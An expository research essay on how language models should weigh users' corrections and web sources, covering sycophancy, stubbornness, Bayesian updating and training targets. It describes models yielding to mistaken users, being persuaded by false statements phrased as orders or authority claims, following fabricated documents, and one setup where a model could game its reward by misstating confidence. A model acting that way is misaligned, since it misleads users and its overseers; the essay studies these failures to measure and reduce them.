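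The stubborn and compliant models are both overconfident by 40 percentage points because neither learns anything from the dispute. Only the last model is calibrated. Its d′ is about 1.7, close to GPT-6 Luna's.

If users were right in only 20% of disputes, a model that never yielded would be right 80% of the time, and one that always yielded would be right 20% of the time. The model that distinguishes valid corrections from invalid ones would also be right 80% of the time if it kept accepting each kind at the same rate, but it could do better by yielding less often. With the same d′, its best policy would be to accept about half of the valid corrections and abandon 5% of its correct answers, which would make 86% of its final answers right.

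So a higher d′ is always better, but the best c depends on the users. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best value is:

c = ln(probability that the user is wrong / probability that the user is right) / d′

By this formula, GPT-6 Luna's low tendency to move toward the user's opinion is appropriate if users are right in about 18% of disputes, and Ministral 14B's higher tendency is appropriate if they are right in about 61%. Which figure is closer to the true rate surely depends on whether the model is used as a homework helper or as a tool for specialists.

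The value of d′ also depends on the questions, which differed between the two groups. An error that is easy to spot on a second look raises d′ regardless of how much weight the model gives the user's opinion. The test left out questions on which the model's answers varied, where a user's opinion should matter most.

How often a model gave way to users on answers didn't predict how often it gave way on actions. In a second experiment, the models acted as support agents allowed to change an account's email address only after the system had verified the user. Llama, which had accepted nearly every correction, never made the change without verification in 960 conversations. In that task, unlike in an ordinary disagreement, the models were told exactly what evidence was sufficient.

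### Does training against sycophancy make models stubborn?

Instructions meant to reduce sycophancy can also make a model reject valid corrections. *Correction or Manipulation?* told models to treat insistence and claims of expertise as reasons to recheck an answer, and to change it only if an argument or the recheck supported the change. When users claimed authority, this cut the share of wrong users Llama gave way to from 97% to 11%, but it also cut the share of valid corrections Llama accepted from 99% to 38%. For GPT-6 Luna, the first figure fell from 7% to 1% and the second from 61% to 32%, mostly because of a change in c, the model's overall threshold for changing an answer. Other instructions can make a model vague. In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026), a warning against sycophancy turned about a fifth of DeepSeek's and Doubao's correct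 answers into expressions of uncertainty when reasoning was off.

Shapira and colleagues found that, of two models, the one that deferred more to users also deferred more to sources described as reliable. Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggested answer 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When a source described as reliable made the suggestion, the figures were 27% and 98%. Opus may have deferred less because it was more confident in its answers, but instructions against sycophancy also lowered both kinds of deference within a single model.

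Agreeing with mistaken users and accepting corrections from reliable sources seem to depend partly on the same weights. In two small open models, Shapira and colleagues set to zero 1,000 weights that supported agreement with mistaken users. This also made the models less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources, but barely changed their general abilities. Selecting weights using examples about sources instead of users found about a third of the same weights, while repeating the original selection with new examples found 70% to 85% of them. This fits Kumar and Chopra's finding that the mechanisms for agreeing with users and with sources are only partly separate.

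Training can have the same side effect. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned on examples of resisting users accepted only 27% to 47% of valid corrections. However, the corrections were bare suggestions from users who said they weren't sure, so rejecting many of them may have been reasonable.

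In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) avoid this difficulty by supplying real evidence, such as an encyclopedia passage. They trained four small open models to keep correct answers under pressure. On a fact-checking task, this reduced how often Llama 3.1 8B gave in by 33 percentage points, but it also reduced how often the model corrected itself after reading the evidence by 54 points. On questions about obscure people and things, the same kind of training reduced giving in by 42 points and increased correction by 10 points, so it doesn't always impair correction.

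After training on both skills together, Llama 3.1 8B gave in 26 points less often on the fact-checking task and corrected itself slightly more often. But the training didn't work for every model and task. Ma and colleagues also always supplied true evidence, so a model could do well by learning to trust anything that looks like a reference note. That would leave it vulnerable to the kind of fabricated evidence that misled models in the medical tests.

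Other researchers have tried to avoid the trade-off. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) pairs each example of a mistaken user with one of a user who is right, so that a model doesn't learn to disagree with everyone. Users are therefore right in half the examples, which is an assumption about how far to trust them. *Sycophancy under Pressure* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on invented dialogues made models more resistant to pressure while keeping them responsive to valid corrections.

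*Room to Reconsider* (2026) counts both the correct answers that models abandon and the mistakes they correct, and finds that the balance between them depends on the length of the reply. When a model has room to reason before it answers, even a challenge that contains no information can help it find its own mistake.

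## Which standard gives a target for deference that can be measured and trained?

Training a model to resist users can make it ignore good corrections, and training it to accept corrections can make it gullible. A developer who wants to avoid both problems needs a target for how much the model should change its belief in response to a given claim from a given source. Philosophers have mostly studied a simpler case, in which the source is an expert who deserves complete trust.

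### Copying an expert

In 1988 the philosopher Haim Gaifman defined an expert as someone whose credence an agent adopts on learning what it is. Roussos (2020), in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, writes this as a condition on the agent's credences:

P(H | the expert's credence in H is x) = x

Suppose a weather app gives a 30% chance that a hurricane will hit London on Thursday. Someone who treats the app as an expert adopts that 30% as their own credence, whatever they thought about hurricanes before.

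Roussos connects the rule to calibration. If the app is calibrated, 30% is a sensible credence for anyone who knows nothing else relevant. Few real forecasters are perfectly calibrated, but Roussos thinks it can still be reasonable to treat them as if they were, because a layperson seldom knows which way they err.

*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) shows that copying an expert on every question is too strict. Suppose a doctor is the best judge of a case but is only 70% sure of it. Someone who learns that the doctor is the best judge is certain of it, so they can't also adopt the doctor's 70%. A popular fix is to adopt the opinion the expert would have after learning that they are the expert. But this rule is too weak. In one example with two possibilities, the expert always gives the true one a credence of only 20%. The rule still permits deference to this expert,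 because an expert who learned that they were the expert could work out which possibility was true. Yet anyone who bet on this expert's actual opinions would lose every time.

Dorst and colleagues propose a different test, in which an agent defers to an expert if, for any decision, it would rather use the expert's credences than its own. They prove this is equivalent to the agent expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than its own on every reasonable measure of accuracy.

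When the trust covers only some questions, it doesn't require copying. Suppose a news service rates rumours about company appointments. Of every four rumours, it gives one a 100% chance, and that one is true. It gives another 0%, and that one is false. It gives the other two 60%, and only one of them is true. A reader who would otherwise give every rumour 50% will make better bets by using the service's figures. But the reader will do better still by treating the service's 60% as 50%. (The numbers come from an example by Dorst and colleagues.)

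Calibrated deference applies the same correction to any partly reliable source. The model should set its confidence in the claim to the probability that the claim is true, given the source's report and its other information. This shifts the log-odds by the logarithm of the report's likelihood ratio.

Gaifman's rule is the special case of calibrated deference in which the model can copy the source's probability without correcting it. A page that names Ben as chief executive in effect gives that claim a probability of 100%, so a model that copied it would become certain. With the reliability figures used earlier, calibrated deference puts the probability at only 32%.

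Roussos objects to working out a likelihood ratio for an expert's report, mainly because it requires a prior for every report that any expert might make and lets an ignorant person's prior dilute a good forecast. In Roussos's own model, the agent adopts the expert's probability as its new credence and adjusts its other credences to match, much as in Jeffrey's rule. This suits the ideal experts Roussos has in mind, but Roussos accepts that an agent's opinion of the source is crucial when the agent has to judge the source and the claim together. A model reading a web page usually has to judge both together.

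### Four tests for a target

A training target for deference should give a number whose correct value we can determine. It should distinguish good shifts in belief from bad ones, and a model shouldn't be able to score well by exploiting a shortcut.

| | AGM revision | Jeffrey's rule | Source model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it give a number? | No | Only for related claims | Yes |
| Can anyone know the right answer? | Yes, if the tester decides what the model must accept | Yes, from the model's own conditional credences | Only with good estimates of the source's reliability and typical errors |
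| Does it separate good shifts from bad? | Not when the question is whether to believe the source | Not for the claim itself | Yes, if those estimates are right |
| What is the cheapest trick? | Accept every claim | Ignore every page | Overstate or understate trust in the page |

The tricks matter because models tend to learn them in training. A model that never changes any credence follows Jeffrey's rule, since the rule takes the new credence in the claim as given. A model that believes everything it reads satisfies AGM's success postulate. Only the source model gives a target for the size of the update, so the other two standards are more useful as extra checks. For example, a model that moves to 32% on Ben should also move to 26% on the new strategy. If it accepts that Ben has replaced Ann, it should stop saying that Ann signs the accounts.

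*Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?* proposes a weaker target that needs no estimate of reliability. A model is "belief-consistent" if, on average, it defers no more often when it is confident in an answer than when it is less confident. This standard is easy to measure and hard to dispute, but a model that always defers or never defers also meets it.

A source can also exploit a model through wording. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026) phrased false statements, such as "the capital of France is London", in 19 ways and showed them to 18 open models. A model counted as persuaded only if it both accepted the false statement and denied the true one. Orders ("Don't forget that..."), emotional appeals and appeals to authority were especially persuasive, but statements hedged with "might" or reported as someone's belief were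 not.

A model can reasonably shift its belief more when a claim cites a named authority, which may be evidence, and less when the claim is hedged with "might", which signals doubt. But a claim is probably no more likely to be right because someone phrases it as an order. A good target would therefore require the same shift for an order as for a plain statement, and training should include both so that the model doesn't learn to shift more when someone insists.

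### The share of the warranted shift

One way to measure calibrated deference is to divide the shift a model made by the shift the evidence warranted:

share = (log-odds after − log-odds before) / ln(likelihood ratio)

The model starts at 5% for Ben, and the page's likelihood ratio is 9, so the warranted shift is ln 9, or 2.20. The table shows the share for several final credences.

| Credence in Ben after the page | Shift in log-odds | Share of the warranted shift |
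|---|---|---|
| 2% | −0.95 | −43% |
| 5% | 0 | 0% |
| 15% | 1.21 | 55% |
| 32% | 2.20 | 100% |
| 90% | 5.14 | 234% |

A model that ends at 15% is too stubborn, and one that ends at 90% is too easily convinced.

This measure is an illustration, but published ones are similar. The correlation in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* doesn't measure how far a model updates. The slope that Imran and colleagues report does, but it compares a model's updates with those that its own likelihoods imply. *BayesBench* (2026) scores seven open models after every turn of a conversation, against Bayesian answers where these can be calculated. It finds errors during the conversation that final-answer accuracy can miss.

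The average share of the warranted shift can hide a failure to distinguish between sources. Suppose a model shifts its log-odds by 1.5 whatever it reads. This is 68% of the warranted shift for a page with a likelihood ratio of 9, and 137% for a page with a ratio of 3. The average is 102%, close to the ideal 100%, even though the model responds identically to both pages. Researchers should therefore report the share separately for strong and weak sources.

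The share is also undefined when the warranted shift is zero, as with a copied page or a user's opinion that adds no new information. In those cases, the difference between the two shifts is a better measure.

The way researchers ask for the prior can change the result. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, GPT-5.5 followed a false sentence 98.4% of the time when it saw only the sentence and the question. The rate was 84.0% when it had first given its own answer in the same conversation. To avoid this effect, researchers should ask for the prior in a separate chat.

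The instructions matter even more. When instructed to answer only from the document, the five models in that study followed the false sentence almost every time. When instructed to use their own knowledge, they did so between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model. A test of deference has to make clear that the model should say what is true, because the warranted shift doesn't apply if the model is only supposed to summarise a document.

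### Where does the right answer come from?

The largest uncertainty is in the likelihood ratio. If an unreliable page would name Ben only 2% of the time instead of half the time, the ratio rises from 9 to 201 and the warranted shift rises to 5.30. The model that ended at 90% would then have made 97% of the warranted shift instead of 234%, so we would judge its answer almost exactly right instead of gullible.

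A tester can state a source's reliability in the prompt, for example that a site names Ben in 90% of cases where he has the job and 10% of cases where he doesn't. The right answer is then exact, and a program can produce thousands of such examples for training. But a model trained on them may learn to trust any statement about reliability, including a website's claims about itself. Some training examples should therefore include false claims of reliability and indicate who made them.

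A tester can ask for the model's own likelihoods, as *BASIL* does, even for a page that nobody has checked. But this tests only whether the model is self-consistent. For example, a model that states 80% trust in a page might jump from 5% to 90% after reading it, which requires a likelihood ratio of 171. The model can become consistent either by moving only to 32% or by raising its stated trust to about 99%. Training that rewards consistency alone does not favor the honest correction. The model's opinion of a source is still useful where no record exists, since Ashkinaze and colleagues found such opinions somewhat informative.

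Researchers can estimate a source's accuracy by counting how often it was right, but they need many checks to estimate it precisely. If a site was right in 18 of 20 checks, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. For a source that answers yes or no and is equally accurate whether the true answer is yes or no, the likelihood ratio could be anywhere from about 2 to 80. With 180 right out of 200, that range narrows to about 6 to 15.

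Developers can also skip the likelihood ratio and score the model's final credences against what turned out to be true. This requires a proper scoring rule, which gives a forecaster its best expected score for reporting its real credence. The Brier score, the squared difference between the credence and the outcome, is proper. Suppose 32% of claims like the one about Ben are true. A model that assigns each of them a credence of 32% has an average Brier score of 0.218, where lower is better. A credence of 5% scores 0.291, and a credence of 90% scores 0.554.

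The absolute difference between credence and outcome isn't a proper scoring rule. If there is a 32% chance that Ben has the job, a model would have an average error of 0.435 by reporting 32% but only 0.32 by reporting 0%. Training it to minimize this error would therefore teach it to report certainty that Ben doesn't have the job.

But a better Brier score doesn't guarantee better decisions. In an example from Dorst and colleagues, an expert assigns a claim a probability of either 90% or 40%. The claim is true 80% of the time when the expert says 90%, and never when the expert says 40%. An agent with a fixed credence of 40% should expect the expert to get a better Brier score. But if an action is worth taking only if the claim is more than 85% likely, the agent would lose on average by letting the expert decide. So it is worth checking models with more than one proper scoring rule, including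 rules that give extra weight to high-stakes thresholds.

Outcome scores can also reward a model for prior knowledge unrelated to deference. If it can already name who runs the company, it can score perfectly while ignoring the page. The test should therefore compare its scores with and without the page, on claims it is uncertain about. The mix of true and false reports should also match actual use, since a model trained where half of all pages are false will give too little weight to results from a good search engine.

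Scoring against outcomes is the hardest of these methods to cheat, but the easiest way to produce training data is to write examples that state each source's reliability. A sensible programme would probably train on both and hold out a set of real sources and outcomes for the final test.

Developers' published rules don't give a numerical target for deference. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, and to be sceptical of low-quality websites. This ranks sources sensibly but doesn't specify how much more a model should change its beliefs in response to a good source than a poor one. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI tells models to treat instructions found in tool results and quoted text as information, not as commands. This rule covers which instructions to obey,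 so a model can follow it and still believe too much of what a web page claims.

### An early test with two kinds of error

Researchers were already measuring both stubbornness and gullibility in 2024. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou) gave six models 1,294 questions about subjects such as drug doses and Olympic records, along with documents that were either correct or altered. Some alterations were slight and others were absurd, such as ten times the right dose.

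When their own answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o followed the document 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%. When only the document was right, both followed it about 90% of the time. Claude was therefore better at telling right documents from wrong ones, not just less likely to follow documents in general. Like a Bayesian, models were also less likely to follow a document when they were confident in their own answer or when the document's figure was far from theirs.

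Wu and colleagues then tried a simple correction that needs no training. They compared the average token probabilities of the model's answers with and without the document, and kept the answer with the higher average. This improved accuracy in all three models tested, but made them somewhat more likely to keep a wrong answer when the document was right. These models are now old, and the two error rates measure only whether a model switched answers, not whether its credence moved by the right amount.

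### Can training teach a model to update?

The clearest success so far comes from puzzles with exact answers. *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces BeliefTrack, a test with two kinds of puzzle. In one, the model must say which rules could explain why some triples of numbers are labelled "yes" and others "no". In the other, it must say which faults could explain an electrical circuit's readings. After each new piece of evidence, a program works out exactly which hypotheses remain possible.

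In some puzzles, the new evidence is redundant, and the model should keep its answer. In others, a message corrects an earlier reading, and the model should bring back the hypotheses that the bad reading had excluded. This is close to revising a belief base, where an agent removes one item and works out the consequences again. A third set of puzzles adds irrelevant pressure, such as an authority's opinion, without changing the evidence.

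Xu and colleagues trained models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several answers and learns from their rewards. The reward was the number of hypotheses that appear in both the model's answer and the correct one, divided by the number that appear in either. If the correct answer contains only one hypothesis and the model lists it along with one other, the model gets half the full reward.

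The table shows failure rates for Qwen3.5-9B. A model failed a puzzle if it made the error in any of three attempts.

| Error | No training | Instructions only | Trained on rules | Trained on circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules: lost a stable answer | 47% | 49% | 6% | 31% |
| Rules: mishandled a correction | 60% | 69% | 8% | 34% |
| Rules: gave in to irrelevant pressure | 84% | 81% | 19% | 42% |
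| Circuits: lost a stable answer | 43% | 47% | 20% | 12% |
| Circuits: mishandled a correction | 63% | 64% | 21% | 16% |
| Circuits: gave in to irrelevant pressure | 95% | 81% | 35% | 16% |

Instructing the model to track the evidence carefully made four of the six rates slightly worse. Training improved all six, even on the kind of puzzle the model hadn't trained on. It also made the model resist pressure, though the training examples contained none. Scores on general tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed.

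Part of the problem was that an untrained model, when Xu and colleagues asked it to rank the hypotheses, sometimes put a correct one first but left it out of its answer. Training made this less common. They also took the average difference between the trained and untrained models' internal activations and added it to the untrained model's activations. This reduced its errors by 46% on average, without changing any weights.

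These results show that training can teach a model to follow evidence, but they don't yet show that it can teach calibrated deference. BeliefTrack treats every official reading as settled unless a message corrects it, and treats every authority's opinion as noise. A model could therefore do well by ignoring authorities altogether, which would be a bad habit in medical settings. Xu and colleagues warn that a model that filters out too much may stop responding to legitimate feedback.

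Training a model on a Bayesian program's answers comes closer to the right target, because those answers reflect uncertainty. Qiu and colleagues tried this in a task where a model recommends one of three flights to a user in each of five rounds, then sees which one the user preferred. From the user's choices, it must work out how much the user cares about price, duration, number of stops and departure time. The researchers trained one copy of the model on the user's actual choices and another on the Bayesian program's recommendations, which are sometimes wrong because the program guesses from limited evidence.

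In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined the resulting models. They found that the Gemma 2 model that had learned from the Bayesian program agreed with it on 84% of recommendations, compared with 69% for the model that had learned from the right answers and 33% expected by chance. Some advantage is unsurprising, since only the first model was trained to imitate the program. But its mistakes were also more sensible. When it disagreed with the program, it gave average probabilities of 52% to the program's second choice and 17% to its last choice, compared with 48% and 26% for the other model.

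A likely reason is that the right answer often can't be worked out from the evidence the model has. After one round, nobody can tell whether a user chose a flight for its price or its departure time. A model trained on the user's next choice has to learn from what looks like luck, whereas one trained on the Bayesian program's answer learns what the evidence so far supports. The same should be true of deference. If a page from a mediocre site happens to be right about Ben, training a model to answer "Ben" with full confidence, rather than with 32%, teaches it to rely too much on the site. A proper scoring rule also avoids this problem, as long as there are enough examples for the luck to average out.

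The flight results may not carry over to unreliable sources. A user's choice is normally good evidence of what the user wants, but a web page may be mistaken or dishonest. When Tsvilodub and colleagues replaced three of the choices with random ones, both trained models agreed with the Bayesian program significantly less often.

The reward can also encourage a model to misstate its confidence. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) describes a comparison method in which a model lists its beliefs before each action and labels each one as, for example, "confirmed", "probable" or "ruled out". Another language model judges whether the list reflects the latest observation and matches the truth. The reward also includes a term for varied certainty labels, so a model could earn more reward by calling some beliefs "probable" when it has no doubts about them. Scoring numerical credences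 with a proper scoring rule would remove that incentive.

### Does a good update help if the prior is wrong?

A model can make 100% of the warranted shift and still be badly wrong. If it starts with a credence of 0.1% in Ben, a page with a likelihood ratio of 9 raises that credence only to 0.9%. A critic could say that a standard is useless if this answer satisfies it.

When the pages are independent, even an absurdly low prior delays the right answer by only a few pages. A model that starts at 5% needs two such pages to pass 50%, one that starts at 0.1% needs four, and one that starts at one in a million needs seven.

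But pages are rarely so independent. If a model assigns a 1% probability to the whole context being staged, the likelihood ratio is capped at 100, and a claim that starts at 0.1% stays below about 9% however many pages the model reads. This may be why Gemini 3 did not accept that it was 2025: its firm prior made trickery seem more likely, and the suspicion of trickery kept the evidence from changing the prior. So the objection is right about coherence as the only target.

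Outcome scores penalise a bad prior, but they don't show where the error is. Suppose Ben's real chance before the page was 30%, because a well-informed reader would have known that Ann was about to leave. The page should then raise it to 79%. A model that starts at 5% can reach 79% only by making 195% of the warranted shift. Training on outcomes could teach it to do that, which would make its answers about chief executives well calibrated but would also make it overreact to pages on subjects where its prior was right.

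Tsvilodub and colleagues similarly asked whether their flight models' remaining errors came from wrong beliefs about the user or from poor use of those beliefs. They estimated the models' beliefs from their internal activations and put them into the exact formula for choosing a flight. For the model trained on the Bayesian program's answers, using the formula raised agreement with the program only from 84% to 86%, so most of the remaining gap came from the beliefs. For the model trained on the right answers, it raised agreement by nine percentage points, to 78%, so that model had been using its beliefs less well.

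Tests of deference can separate the two errors more simply by scoring the model's credences both before and after it sees the page. For facts that change, such as who runs a company, researchers could group questions by how long ago the training data ended. If a model is 95% sure of facts that are two years old and only 80% of them still hold, it should learn to be less sure of them before it reads anything.
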